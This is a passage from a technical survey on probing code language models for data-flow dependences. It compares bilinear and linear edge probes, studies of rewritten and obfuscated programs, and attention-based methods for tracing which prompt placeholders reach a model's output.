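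Predicting a word's grammatical parent requires a score that depends on the two words jointly, and Hewitt and Liang's simplest probe for this task was bilinear. For each word, it scored all the words in the sentence as possible parents and compared them using a softmax. If the score were just the sum of a term for the word and a term for the candidate parent, the word's own term would be the same for every candidate and would cancel in the softmax. The probe would then predict the same parent for every word in the sentence.

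Bilinear probes have also found relations in language models. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) fitted one matrix per relation between the states of a subject and an object. It compared models with and without the reversal curse, in which a model learns a fact in one direction but cannot answer in the other. In a model without the curse, the probe's precision rose sharply in layers 6 to 9. This fits the mathematics, since transposing the matrix gives the reversed relation with the same score. However, the model had already learned these facts, whereas it would have to work out data dependences afresh for each program.

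The drawback of a bilinear probe is its size. For states of 5,120 numbers, as in the tool-call study, a linear edge probe has 10,240 weights and a full bilinear probe has about 26 million. Restricting B to rank 10, so that it compares only ten features from each state, reduces the number of weights to 102,400.

Attention suggests a less arbitrary restriction, because an attention head's comparison of a query with a key is itself bilinear:

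$$q_t\cdot k_i = h_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_i .$$

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2022) argues that a probe meant to measure what a component could extract should have exactly the same form as that component. The paper's probe, built like an attention head, recovered most of the syntax tree from the language models BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. On this principle, a bilinear edge probe the size of one head measures whether the next layer could find the dependence in a single comparison. It doesn't measure whether any head in the network makes that comparison, and the paper leaves open whether the models use the syntax the probe recovered.

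### When the readout does the work

In network B, no unit in the hidden layer holds s, but a readout with a product term recovers it by computing the XOR of m and r, which the layer does hold. A bilinear probe can do the same with programs. If line 1's state contains the name it assigns and line 3's state contains the name it uses, the probe can find the edge by matching the names, even if the network never matched them.

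Overwritten variables can distinguish these cases. In the four-line program from the opening section, matching names would wrongly connect line 1 to line 4, even though line 3 overwrites x. If the model's positions attend only to earlier ones, line 1's state cannot reflect this later overwrite. To reject this pair but accept line 1 as the source for line 2, the probe must use a difference between the states of lines 2 and 4. That difference could be distance, because the false edge spans three lines and the true ones span one or two. A good test set would therefore include true edges that are longer than the false ones.

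Bilinear probes can also memorise. Dropout, which randomly blanks some of a probe's inputs during fitting, lowered the accuracy of Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe on their arbitrary rules from 82.4% to 73.7%, and its accuracy on real grammar rose slightly to 90.4%. Limiting a bilinear probe can therefore make its success more informative without reducing its accuracy on real grammar, but the right limit varies by task.

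Some of the problem remains even when the probe is linear, because a wide network can provide the nonlinear features. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give an informal version of a classical result: with enough random features, a linear readout can recover a broad class of properties to any desired accuracy. In their simulation, an untrained network transformed two numbers, and a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide.

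They also propose running the prediction in reverse, from the property to the activations. If the two numbers account for one unit of variance in the activations and unrelated features account for four, the reverse score is 1/5, or 0.2, even though a probe may still recover the numbers perfectly. At a width of 1,024, the untrained network's reverse score was about 0.2. Networks trained to make the numbers linearly available scored 0.78 without a penalty on large weights and 0.99 with one.

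Kutluozen and colleagues apply this test to images, and it suits a small set of factors that should dominate a representation. Data flow is only a small part of what a language model must encode about a program, so a low reverse score would be unsurprising even if the model represented every edge. They also suggest fitting a probe in one visual style and testing it in another. That method is easier to adapt to programs, because researchers can change a program's style without changing its dependences.

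Random features do not remove the four-pair limit on a linear edge probe, because the probe still adds one number from the first state to one from the second, however many features the network computes within each state.

Interventions face the same trade-off when researchers describe a network's internal state in flexible ways. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm that the network might implement and look for a map between its variables and the activations. They then patch part of the mapped activations and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that any network can pass this test for any algorithm if the map is unrestricted and five assumptions hold. The main ones are that the network solves the task, every layer preserves all the information in the input, and every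 layer can still lead to any output.

The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but the experiments also tested untrained ones. In each test sentence, one person gives something to another, and the model must name the recipient. With a flexible nonlinear map, randomly initialised Pythia language models matched the proposed algorithm perfectly in these tests, although they could not do the task. A linear map came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model.

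The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names absent from the fitting data. An alignment can therefore be perfect on familiar names without capturing a general rule. The linear map's results followed the model's own performance more closely. Sutter and colleagues find it tempting to conclude from this that the linear map is more faithful, but say they cannot justify this formally. Their linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may have learned part of the task too.

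### Failed and successful edge probes

If a linear edge probe fails on the crossed pairs of a single program, that is no evidence about the network, because the probe would fail on any network. A failure on pairs pooled from many programs suggests that the states don't linearly mark which places supply values and which use them, though it could also mean that the researcher had too few examples. The network may still represent the dependences in a form that a probe can read only by multiplying features of the two states, or in a later state that the probe never received.

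If a probe still succeeds after controls for position, surface text and an untrained network, that is good evidence that the states encode which places supply values and which use them. It cannot show that the probe matches each user to its own supplier, because the probe cannot express that match when two chains cross.

To test for matching, a researcher could fit a low-rank bilinear probe and apply it to crossed pairs whose variable names did not appear in the fitting data. If the probe succeeds on a trained network but fails when refitted to an untrained one, training has made the states easier to match, though the names may still be compared in the probe rather than in the network. If the probe also picks the right source when several earlier lines, at varying distances, assign the same name, the network has probably tracked which assignment still holds.

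## What probes find in models of code, before and after the code is rewritten

Sun and Kazakov had to label their tool-call edges by searching for shared strings. For ordinary programs, a static analyser can instead trace the dependences without running the code and label thousands of them with little effort. Researchers can also rewrite a program so that it looks different but computes the same thing, which separates the dependences from the surface cues that usually accompany them.

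### How an analyser builds a data-flow graph

The analyser first parses the program into an abstract syntax tree, whose leaves are the program's tokens and whose inner nodes are constructs such as assignments and loops. It then goes through the statements in the order in which they could run, keeping a table of the assignments that might have supplied each variable's current value. An assignment replaces the variable's entry in the table, and a use of the variable adds an edge from every assignment listed there. Take the four-line program from the opening section again:

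```
1   x = read()
2   y = x + 1
3   x = 5
4   z = x + y
```

At line 2, the table lists line 1 as the source of x, so the analyser draws an edge from line 1 to line 2. Line 3 replaces that entry. At line 4, the table lists line 3 for x and line 2 for y, so the analyser draws the other two edges, from line 3 to line 4 and from line 2 to line 4.

Studies of code models often use a finer graph, with a node for every occurrence of a variable and two kinds of edge. The x in line 2 "comes from" the x in line 1, and the y in line 2 is "computed from" the x beside it. The program has three edges of each kind. A "comes from" edge joins two occurrences of the same name, so a probe can often predict it by comparing names.

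The graph becomes approximate when the program branches. If line 3 were "if y > 3: x = 5", the analyser would record both line 1 and line 3 as possible sources for line 4, although any single run uses only one. It also has to approximate, or give no answer, when two names refer to the same list or when the program calls code that the analyser has no access to. A sound analyser reports every edge that might exist, but the lighter ones that researchers run on large collections of code may miss some.

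### Clustering pairs of identifiers

Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, tested whether hidden states distinguish the two kinds of edge from each other and from no edge. They took pairs of identifiers from 130 Python functions and joined each pair's hidden states end to end, so each pair became one point in a high-dimensional space. They grouped the points with DirectProbe, an algorithm by Zhou and Srikumar that has no weights to train.

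DirectProbe starts by treating every pair as its own cluster. It merges the nearest clusters that share a label, but only if the merged cluster's convex hull (the smallest convex region containing all its points) does not overlap the hull of a cluster with a different label. When no more merges are possible, it gives each new pair the label of the nearest cluster. For example, suppose the points at 1, 2, 6 and 7 on a line are edges and the point at 4 is not. DirectProbe merges 1 with 2 and 6 with 7, but it cannot merge those two clusters because the merged hull would contain 4. It ends with three clusters for two labels. Anand and colleagues call an encoding linear if each label needs only one cluster, because flat boundaries can then separate the labels.

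They clustered 80% of 4,500 pairs, with equal numbers for each label, and tested on the rest. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Model and layer | No edge | Comes from | Computed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, layer 5 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| CodeBERT, layer 12 (last) | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| GraphCodeBERT, layer 5 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| GraphCodeBERT, last layer | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
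| UniXcoder, layer 5 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| UniXcoder, layer 12 (last) | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| CodeT5, layer 5 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| CodeT5, last layer | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| CodeGen, layer 8 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| CodeGen, last layer | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The method recognises edges well but often reports edges that don't exist. In a real program, most pairs of identifiers have no edge between them. If unrelated pairs outnumber edges by 20 to 1, a method with an accuracy of 0.70 on unrelated pairs would report about six false edges for every true one.

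Shared names could produce this pattern, and so could distance, because edges tend to join nearby tokens. Anand and colleagues report no control for either. The first two models in the table, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, give another reason for doubt. They have the same architecture and almost the same scores, although only GraphCodeBERT trained on data-flow graphs. CodeBERT may have learned data flow from code alone, or the method may be detecting cues that both models preserve.

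*INSPECT* (Karmakar and Robbes, 2023) fitted linear probes for 15 properties of Java code to eight code models and, as a control that would help here, to BERT, a model trained on ordinary English. Code models trained with structural information generally did better, but BERT was competitive on some tasks. Karmakar and Robbes also point out that always answering yes is right 90% of the time on one of Troshin and Chirkova's tasks, predicting whether a variable has been declared.

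Anand and colleagues conclude that the models encode data flow and simple syntactic relations but not finer syntax. To test syntax, they used DirectProbe to predict how many steps apart a keyword and an identifier were in the syntax tree, a distance that distinguishes, for example, a function's name from its parameters. On GraphCodeBERT's last layer, accuracy fell from 0.79 for two steps to 0.49 for six, where guessing would give 0.20. The data-flow and syntax tasks differ in the number of labels and the kinds of token, so the scores don't show how much better the models encode one than the other.

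They also conclude that models with billions of parameters encode code relations worse than smaller ones. Their attention measurements support this for data flow, but their clustering results don't. At the last layer, the two-billion-parameter CodeT5+ scored 0.63, 0.89 and 0.92 on the three labels, slightly above the much smaller CodeT5's score on each. The largest model in the study had 3.7 billion parameters, so the results describe an early generation of code models.

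### What the number of clusters reveals

DirectProbe usually needed more clusters than labels, from which Anand and colleagues infer that the models encode data flow nonlinearly. The cluster sizes make this inference look weak. For CodeBERT's last layer, DirectProbe put 3,599 of the 3,600 pairs into three clusters, one per label, and the remaining pair into a fourth. UniXcoder, CodeT5 and PLBART gave the same result. GraphCodeBERT's pairs were more divided, with the computed-from pairs split into clusters of 1,008, 176 and 1.

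The small number of clusters shows that the experiment hardly tested whether the hidden states match each use of a variable to its own source. In the crossed pattern from the previous section, the two true edges and the two crossed pairs use the same four hidden states, so the midpoint of the two edges is also the midpoint of the two crossed pairs. A convex hull contains the midpoint of any two of its points. If all four pairs were in the data, one cluster for the edges and one for the non-edges would therefore overlap at this midpoint, and DirectProbe would have to split one of them. The bimodal version of CodeT5+ needed exactly three clusters, so its 3,600 pairs cannot have included a complete crossed pattern with two edges of the same kind. For CodeBERT, any such pattern must have involved the one pair left over.

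Anand and colleagues also compared the graphs directly with attention. Earlier studies had ignored attention weights of 0.3 or below, which make up over 99.5% of all weights, and had favoured heads that mostly attend to the next token. With a threshold of 0.05, the best heads covered about half of the data-flow edges and 30% to 40% of the syntactic ones. Attention alone doesn't show that the models used these dependencies.

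### State-space models and transformers

Wu, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code*, applied the same method to two models of similar size trained on the same amount of data. RoCoder is a transformer, while CodeSSM moves information between tokens with state-space layers instead of attention. Each of these layers has one learned set of weights, or kernel, for earlier tokens and another for later tokens. The weights depend on how far away a token is, not on its content.

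Wu and colleagues report that CodeSSM and RoCoder did about equally well on data-flow edges in the early layers, but that CodeSSM did significantly better in the deeper layers, where RoCoder's scores fell. CodeSSM also did better on syntax. Its best layer for data flow was layer 8, where one kernel gives more weight to nearby tokens and the other to distant ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that this combination helps a layer capture more kinds of relation.

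CodeSSM's data-flow accuracy was highest on the longest programs, which had 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, although it was trained on sequences of only 256 tokens. One edge in these programs joins two occurrences of "positions" that are 1,486 tokens apart. Tracking a value over that distance would be impressive, but both ends of the edge have the same name, so name matching could also explain the result. Distance could also be a better clue in longer programs, if unrelated identifiers are usually further apart than related ones. Controls for name and distance would distinguish these explanations.

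When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the two models to infer the types of variables, CodeSSM lost some syntactic and data-flow information, while RoCoder improved on short-range syntax. The early kernels in CodeSSM also shifted towards nearby tokens. This diagnosis led the researchers to give each layer eight kernels, which raised CodeSSM's F1 score on type inference from 59.24 to 61.22. But the higher score doesn't show that the loss of data-flow information caused the original weakness.

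### Changing what the instructions mean

DirectProbe has no trainable weights, but it still fits its clusters to the labels, which leaves open how much the readout contributes. Jin and Rinard addressed that question in 2024, in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a transformer on programs that move a robot around a grid. Probes could recover the intermediate states of the grid, which do not appear in the program text.

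The probe might have learned to interpret the instructions by itself, from activations that recorded only the text of the program. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the activations but changed what the instructions meant, so that the same programs produced different intermediate program states. They then trained a new probe to predict these states from the original activations. If the activations recorded only the text, the new probe should have done as well as the first. It did worse, which suggests that the model encoded something specific to the original meaning of the instructions.

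This control would also suit edge probes. A researcher could invent a language in which the first assignment to a variable is permanent and later ones have no effect. The four-line program would look the same, but line 4 would take x from line 1 instead of line 3. The researcher could then fit one probe to the real edges and another to the edges of the invented language. If both probes did equally well, the hidden states would probably contain just names and their order. Neither Anand and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report such a control.

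### Four ways to rewrite a program

Rewriting, by contrast, changes a program's text but keeps its meaning. Programmers use four common techniques to hide how their code works, and each can be applied to the four-line program.

Renaming replaces x, y and z with other names. It leaves the dependence graph unchanged except for its labels.

Dead code adds statements that don't affect the result. Inserting "w = x * 2" after line 1 adds a data-flow edge from line 1 to the new line, but nothing uses w, and the three original edges remain.

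An opaque predicate is a condition that always has the same outcome but looks as if it could go either way. Suppose the following line comes between lines 3 and 4:

```
if y * (y + 1) % 2 == 1: x = y
```

One of any two consecutive integers is even, so y(y + 1) is always even and the assignment never runs. An analyser that doesn't account for this will report that line 4 might use the value of x assigned in the new line.

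Control-flow flattening breaks the program into blocks and puts them inside a loop. A new variable, s, determines which block runs next, so the blocks can appear in any order in the text:

```
s = 2
while s != 0:
    if s == 3:
        z = x + y      # old line 4
        s = 0
    elif s == 4:
        y = x + 1      # old line 2
        s = 1
    elif s == 1:
        x = 5          # old line 3
        s = 3
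    elif s == 2:
        x = read()     # old line 1
        s = 4
```

If the user types 7, z is still 13. The values still flow along the same three edges, though s adds dependences of its own. But an analyser that ignores the value of s must assume that any block can follow any other, so it will report two false edges, from old line 1 to old line 4 and from old line 3 to old line 2.

| Rewriting | Real edges among the original lines | What a simple analyser reports |
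|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 3 | The same 3 edges |
| Dead code | 3 | The same 3, plus a real edge to the unused line |
| Opaque predicate | 3 | The same 3, plus false edges through a line that never runs |
| Flattening | 3 | The same 3, plus 2 false edges among the original lines |

After flattening, the analyser reports the same five edges it would get by matching every assignment of a name to every use of that name, because it can no longer tell what order the statements run in. An analyser that tracks s can recover the order, unless the obfuscator calculates s in a way that is hard to predict.

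Flattening also makes data flow harder to probe, because the use of x and y in old line 4 now appears before any of the assignments that supply them. A model that reads from left to right has not read those assignments at that point, so its hidden state there cannot encode them as sources. It could only encode the dependence later, for example at the end of the program. A probe that had learned that sources come before uses would also fail.

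### Misleading names

In *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) tested how misleading names affect probes for types, such as integer or list of strings. They generated 90,000 programs in each of three forms: Java, Python with type annotations and Python without them. Each program calls a function whose name is partly hidden, and they applied linear probes to the model's hidden state at the gap. One probe predicts the type of the function's argument and another the type of its result.

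This task involves data flow, although types are not themselves data-flow edges. In Python without annotations, an argument's type is visible where the program assigns the variable, not where it passes the variable to the function. If the hidden state at the call encodes the type, that information must have come from elsewhere in the text. However, the paper's example program has only one variable to pass, so the model could represent that an integer is present without working out which variable holds it. A stricter test would add variables of other types that the call doesn't use.

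Names were random in the original programs, but every name in the altered ones stated a wrong type, so an integer might have a name that identified it as a string. The scores below are selectivities, meaning the probe's accuracy minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels, multiplied by 100. With eight types, a perfect probe would score about 87.5 if accuracy on the control task were no better than chance.

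| Model and language | Argument type, random names | Argument type, misleading names | Result type, random names | Result type, misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, Java | 87 | 71 | 83 | 72 |
| SantaCoder, untyped Python | 85 | 76 | 40 | 32 |
| CodeLlama, Java | 87 | 74 | 91 | 80 |
| CodeLlama, untyped Python | 84 | 61 | 44 | 32 |

Most of the signal remained after the code was rewritten, so the probes were not relying on names alone. But misleading names lowered scores somewhat even in Java, where the program declares every type. They lowered scores more when a probe was fitted on one language and tested on another. For example, a probe fitted to CodeLlama on Java scored 77 for argument types in annotated Python with random names, and 36 with misleading names.

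The meaning of these drops depends on whether Gorgone and Carcassi refitted the probes to the renamed programs. They say they trained a separate probe for each evaluation setting, but they may have counted only the languages as settings. If they refitted the probes, misleading names made the types harder to read from the activations with any linear probe. If they didn't, the information may have remained just as accessible but in a slightly different form.

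Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, replaced variable names with short random strings and ran unit tests to confirm that each function still worked. They then measured the cosine similarity between the average hidden states of the original and renamed versions. Similarity was highest in the middle layers, at layers 8 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and 31 to 43 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. A linear probe for the syntactic role of each token did worst within the same ranges, at layer 9 of the Llama model and layer 36 of the Qwen model.

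Yin and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent what code does more than how the programmer wrote it, so these layers are a natural place to look for dependences that survive renaming. But averaging over tokens discards most of the information about which values flow where. Changing the source of one variable might alter the average less than renaming every variable does, even though only the first change affects the dependence graph.

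### Edits that change a variable's role

A good probe for dependences should ignore renaming and respond when an edit changes where a value comes from. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) tested both requirements, but with probes for the roles of variables rather than for individual dependences. The roles come from a classification by Jorma Sajaniemi in which, for example, a gatherer accumulates values, a stepper moves through a predictable sequence, and a most-recent holder keeps the latest value it has received.

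A variable's role depends partly on data flow. In the statement "total = total + latest", the new total depends on the old one, and total is a gatherer. If a programmer changes this to "total = latest", that dependence disappears and total becomes a most-recent holder. The two statements share most of their text, so telling the roles apart is much harder for a probe that relies on surface cues.

Vasson and colleagues labelled roles in 126,926 files with Joern, a static analysis tool that combines a program's syntax, control flow and data dependences in one graph. They fitted linear probes to five language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The test used 4,238 matched pairs, each with one variable that had a given role and a similar variable without that label. They fixed all the probes before the tests described below.

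| Test | Probe on hidden states | Predictor using code text | Predictor using variable names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names, AUROC | about 0.89 | 0.740 | 0.602 |
| Neutral names, AUROC | 0.878 to 0.887 | 0.723 | 0.492 |
| Original ranked above role-changing edit | 0.813 to 0.877 | 0.750 | 0.500 |

The AUROCs in the table cover a subset of 100 pairs per role. On the full test set, the probes scored between 0.906 and 0.913. Neutral renaming lowered the probes' score by only 0.006 to 0.017, but it changed just the name of the variable in question, so the probes could still have used comments and other names.

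Results on the edited programs were more mixed. Given an original program and a version in which the variable had lost its role, the probes usually scored the original higher. Yet at the thresholds chosen on validation data, they classified 68% to 71% of the edited variables as having the old role. For example, if the threshold is 0.5, a probe that scores the original 0.9 and the edited version 0.7 ranks them correctly but misclassifies the edited version. This is a serious weakness for an auditor, who usually has no earlier version of the program to compare.

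Predictions from the text alone also ranked 75% of the edited pairs correctly, so the probes' advantage was 6 to 13 percentage points. This is decent evidence that the hidden states respond to changes in how a program uses a variable, but much weaker than the AUROCs of 0.9 suggest.

The probes also did much worse when Vasson and colleagues read the hidden state at the variable's own name, ranking only 49.5% to 59.4% of the edited pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% to 91.5% at the end of the statement. These figures come from one of the four layers the researchers tested in each model. In "total = total + latest", a left-to-right model processes the first "total" before the expression that will be assigned to it. An edge probe may therefore fail because it reads the hidden state at the wrong position.

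Vasson and colleagues then changed the models' activations while the models wrote code, using features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into a small number of active parts. Removing features associated with a role made the role disappear in 131 of 187 cases for Gemma 3 12B, but the resulting program passed its tests in only 15. Across the three Gemma models they tested, the rate of role changes in programs that passed was not clearly higher than with random features. These results give little reason to think the models use these particular features to control a variable's role.

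### How models and analysers cope with rewritten code

Rewriting code without changing what it does can also change models' answers. Vasson and colleagues cite *ReCode* (2023), which found that models generated code less reliably after changes to names, syntax, formatting and documentation. They also cite a 2025 study by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, which found that similar changes made models' predictions of a program's output unstable. But a 2023 study by Ahmed and colleagues found that models trained to fill in masked code kept much of their predictive ability after names were changed and operands and branches were reordered.

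These results concern fairly mild rewriting and models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how current models would handle a flattened program. A wrong answer also doesn't show whether the model failed to represent a dependence or made an arithmetic mistake after representing it correctly.

Static analysers have the opposite strengths. Renaming has no effect on an analyser that follows assignments, but flattening can make it report so many false edges that the real ones are hard to find. A lighter analyser may also miss real edges if it stops searching when the control flow becomes too complicated.

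Analysers make mistakes on ordinary code as well. Vasson and colleagues had people check an analyser's role labels for 660 variables. People agreed with 85.5% of the roles it assigned, but it found only 67.8% of the roles they identified, and 46.7% for most-recent holders. Some of these errors may come from the rules that define the roles rather than from the underlying data-flow graph. They still affect the probes, because some of the variables used as negative examples probably did have the role.

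### Testing a probe and an analyser on the same rewritten programs

None of the studies above runs an edge probe and an analyser on the same obfuscated programs and compares both with the true edges. An experiment could make this comparison by taking the true edges from the original programs, where the analyser works best, and recording where rewriting moves each statement. In the flattened program above, for instance, the edge from line 1 to line 2 becomes an edge from the last block to the second block.

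The researchers could check these labels by running the programs and recording which assignment supplied each value. This record is exact for the inputs they try, but it can miss data-flow edges that appear only with other inputs. They would also run each program's tests before and after rewriting to confirm that its behaviour hadn't changed.

They would then fit a linear probe and a low-rank bilinear probe to the original programs and test both, without refitting, on rewritten versions of unseen programs. A second pair of probes, fitted to rewritten code, would show whether any drop in accuracy occurred because the information was missing or only because its form had changed. Because flattening can put a source after its use, all the probes should have access to states at the end of the program as well as at the two statements. The controls would be predictors that use only names or positions,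 and probes of an untrained network.

The researchers would run the analyser on the same rewritten programs and score its edges against the same labels. They should report missed and false edges separately, since a sound analyser and a probe will tend to make different errors. The test should also include small edits that change an edge, such as deleting line 3 so that line 4 takes x from line 1. Otherwise, a probe whose output doesn't depend on the program's details could appear robust.

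If a probe reports the two false edges in the flattened program, it has probably matched names, as the simple analyser in effect does. If it rejects them and still finds the three real edges, including in programs with new names and a different order of blocks, the model has probably inferred the order in which the blocks run. The probe could then help an analyser by indicating which of its many possible edges to check first.

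## Frozen readouts and flow analysis on the same calls

Xu and colleagues have already run a side-by-side test for internal flow like the one just proposed for programs. They collected calls that open-source programs make to language models and asked which placeholders in each prompt reached the recorded output. On these calls, they scored a probe of hidden states, their own readout of attention weights and seven other methods against the same labels.

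### The calls and their labels

The readouts and their thresholds came from an old batch of 8,105 pairs, each consisting of a placeholder and an output. The test used a new batch of 4,918 pairs for each of four models, drawn from 2,103 repository families (a repository and its forks). The two batches share no repository or source file, so a readout could not do well just by relying on features specific to the projects used to fit it. Three of the models, Qwen3-8B, Granite 4.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B, are transformers. The fourth, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, is a hybrid with attention in only 4 of its 42 layers.

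Running thousands of other people's programs would have required their keys, services and users. Xu and colleagues instead had a language model propose a plausible value for each placeholder from the surrounding code. Three of the researchers judged 95 of 100 values plausible. When other models proposed new values for 100 placeholders, 96% to 98% of the labels stayed the same. These checks show that the values are reasonable, but real queries and retrieved documents may be longer and messier than the proposed ones.

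Three language models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1) supplied the labels. Each received the full prompt, the placeholder and the output, and labelled whether the output visibly reflected the placeholder's content or a decision based on it. The models then received one another's reasons for up to three rounds, and the majority answer became the label. Before sharing reasons, their Fleiss' kappa was 0.76, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the researchers also labelled 200 pairs, and the kappa for all five labellers was 0.74. By these labels, 12% to 14% of the placeholders did not reach the output.

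### The methods

Some of the methods change the input. Leave-one-out removes a placeholder and measures how much less probable the recorded output becomes. ContextCite makes 32 random removals and fits a linear model to their effects. Replacement swaps the placeholder's value for one that a language model wrote.

GIF, the measure by Štorek and colleagues, uses gradients and Fisher information. Xu and colleagues tested it on the next token, as its designers intended, and also summed it over the first 32 output tokens, which worked better.

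AttnTrace and AT2 use attention. AttnTrace averages a placeholder's five highest attention scores, while AT2 learns a weight for each attention head to predict the effects of removals. RTBAS combines attention with gradients and passes the result to a small recurrent network.

Sightline, the readout that Xu and colleagues propose, takes three numbers from every head: the average reading mass of the placeholder over the positions that predict the output, the highest reading mass at any of them, and the placeholder's share of the head's attention to the prompt. It uses their logarithms, so that a change from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as a change from 0.1 to 1. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, which gives 3,456 numbers. A logistic regression learns one weight for each number and then stays fixed.

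These numbers cover only direct attention from the output to the placeholder. On Qwen3-8B, this route accounted for a median of 71% of the effect of removing a placeholder, and adding two-step routes did not improve the readout.

The hidden-state probe is trained the same way but on different inputs. It pools the hidden states over the placeholder and over the positions that predict the output, at a middle layer and the last layer. It also uses the entry-by-entry product of the two pooled vectors as input.

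### Accuracy on new repositories

Because nearly nine in ten placeholders do reach the output, plain accuracy would reward a method that reports them all. The main score is therefore Macro-F1. For one class, with TP correct detections, FP false alarms and FN misses,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

and Macro-F1 is the average of this score over the two classes, here multiplied by 100.

Suppose 87 of 100 placeholders reach the output and 13 do not. Reporting all 100 as flows gives an F1 of 93 for flows and 0 for non-flows, so the Macro-F1 is about 47. A method that correctly prunes nine of the 13 non-flows and wrongly prunes four flows scores 82. One that correctly prunes six non-flows and wrongly prunes six flows scores 70.

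| Method | Evidence | Macro-F1, range over four models |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline | Attention, each head separately | 81.1 to 86.7 |
| Replacement | Changed value | 78.7 to 80.5 |
| ContextCite | Removal | 76.6 to 79.1 |
| Leave-one-out | Removal | 75.2 to 78.8 |
| RTBAS | Attention and gradients | 72.9 to 74.1 |
| AT2 | Attention | 71.3 to 75.9 |
| Hidden-state probe | Hidden states | 70.0 to 72.1 |
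| AttnTrace | Attention | 65.2 to 70.3 |
| GIF, 32 tokens | Gradients and Fisher information | 59.6 to 67.8 |
| GIF, next token | Gradients and Fisher information | 47.0 to 61.3 |

Sightline led replacement by 4.5 to 6.2 points on the three transformers, with confidence intervals that exclude zero. On the hybrid, its leads over replacement and ContextCite were too small to be conclusive.

The hidden-state probe did poorly compared with simple baselines. Although it had access to thousands of activations, it was about as accurate as matching on the longest string shared by the placeholder and the output, which scored around 70 on the three models for which the comparison is available. A classifier that used only the number of placeholders and the lengths of the prompt, placeholder and output scored 64.0 to 65.6.

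Sightline had an advantage over most of the other methods because it learned from the labels. Xu and colleagues therefore refitted the seven other methods with the same labels, the lengths and the placeholder count. These methods still trailed Sightline by 3.2 to 23.8 points. The hidden-state probe had already learned from the labels, so this advantage cannot explain why it trailed Sightline by 9.7 to 16.0 points.

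Using attention weights did not guarantee a good score either, since AttnTrace uses them and did worse than the hidden-state probe. Much of Sightline's lead came from keeping the heads separate. Averaging the heads within each layer lowered its score by 6.6 to 13.7 points, nearly as much as its whole lead over the probe. When the researchers did not let the readout lower its score as a head's attention rose, its AUROC on the development data fell from 0.965 to about 0.92. This fits their theoretical result that attention in some heads can be strong when there is no flow.

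### Planted values

Labels made by language models could be wrong in ways that favour one method. As a check, Xu and colleagues wrote 150 prompts for each model, each prompt with a unique name, word, number or web address in a placeholder. If the output repeated this value exactly, the value must have come from the prompt. This happened in 476 outputs across the four models.

Sightline reported all 476 flows. Depending on the model, AttnTrace found 34% to 76% of them and RTBAS found 42% to 77%. Sightline's result implies, with 95% confidence, that the readout misses fewer than 3% of such flows in each model. But the test doesn't measure false alarms, because a rule that reports every placeholder would also find all 476. It also covers only exact copies, which a string search would find without any access to the model.

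### Duplicated content and confident outputs

The theory predicted that removal would fail when the prompt contains the same content more than once, and that gradients would fail when the model is nearly certain of its output.

For the first prediction, the researchers added up to two extra copies of a value to the prompt, along with an unrelated passage. They kept the cases in which the output still contained the value, then measured how often each method scored the original placeholder above the unrelated passage. For the second prediction, they used the 20% of outputs on which each model was most confident. In these outputs, Qwen3-8B gave all other tokens a combined probability that averaged below 1%.

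| Method | AUROC with two extra copies | AUROC on the most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 0.990 to 1.000 | 0.909 to 0.960 |
| Replacement | 0.883 to 0.918 | 0.873 to 0.901 |
| ContextCite | 0.649 to 0.904 | 0.894 to 0.902 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.540 to 0.688 | 0.842 to 0.889 |
| RTBAS | 0.842 to 0.987 | 0.828 to 0.885 |
| AT2 | 0.882 to 0.996 | 0.879 to 0.894 |
| AttnTrace | 0.706 to 0.959 | 0.786 to 0.863 |
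| GIF, 32 tokens | 0.626 to 0.737 | 0.625 to 0.753 |

Both predictions held. Leave-one-out had scored between 0.929 and 0.966 without the extra copies, so duplication removed most of its signal. Sightline's near-perfect scores on this test are less impressive than they look, because an unrelated passage is easy to tell apart from the source of a value. On confident outputs, Sightline's lead was large over GIF but modest and sometimes inconclusive over removal methods.

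In a further intervention experiment on Qwen3-8B's confident outputs, the researchers replaced each placeholder's value several times and regenerated the output each time. For 84 of the labelled flows, the first replacement left the output unchanged but another one altered it. Trying only the first replacement would have missed these flows. Sightline reported 79.8% of them, ContextCite 61.9% and leave-one-out 46.4%.

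### Thresholds that miss 1% of flows

A security auditor may care less about Macro-F1 than about how many inputs a method can rule out while missing very few true flows. To compare methods on this basis, Xu and colleagues set each method's threshold so that it would miss at most 1% of flows on average.

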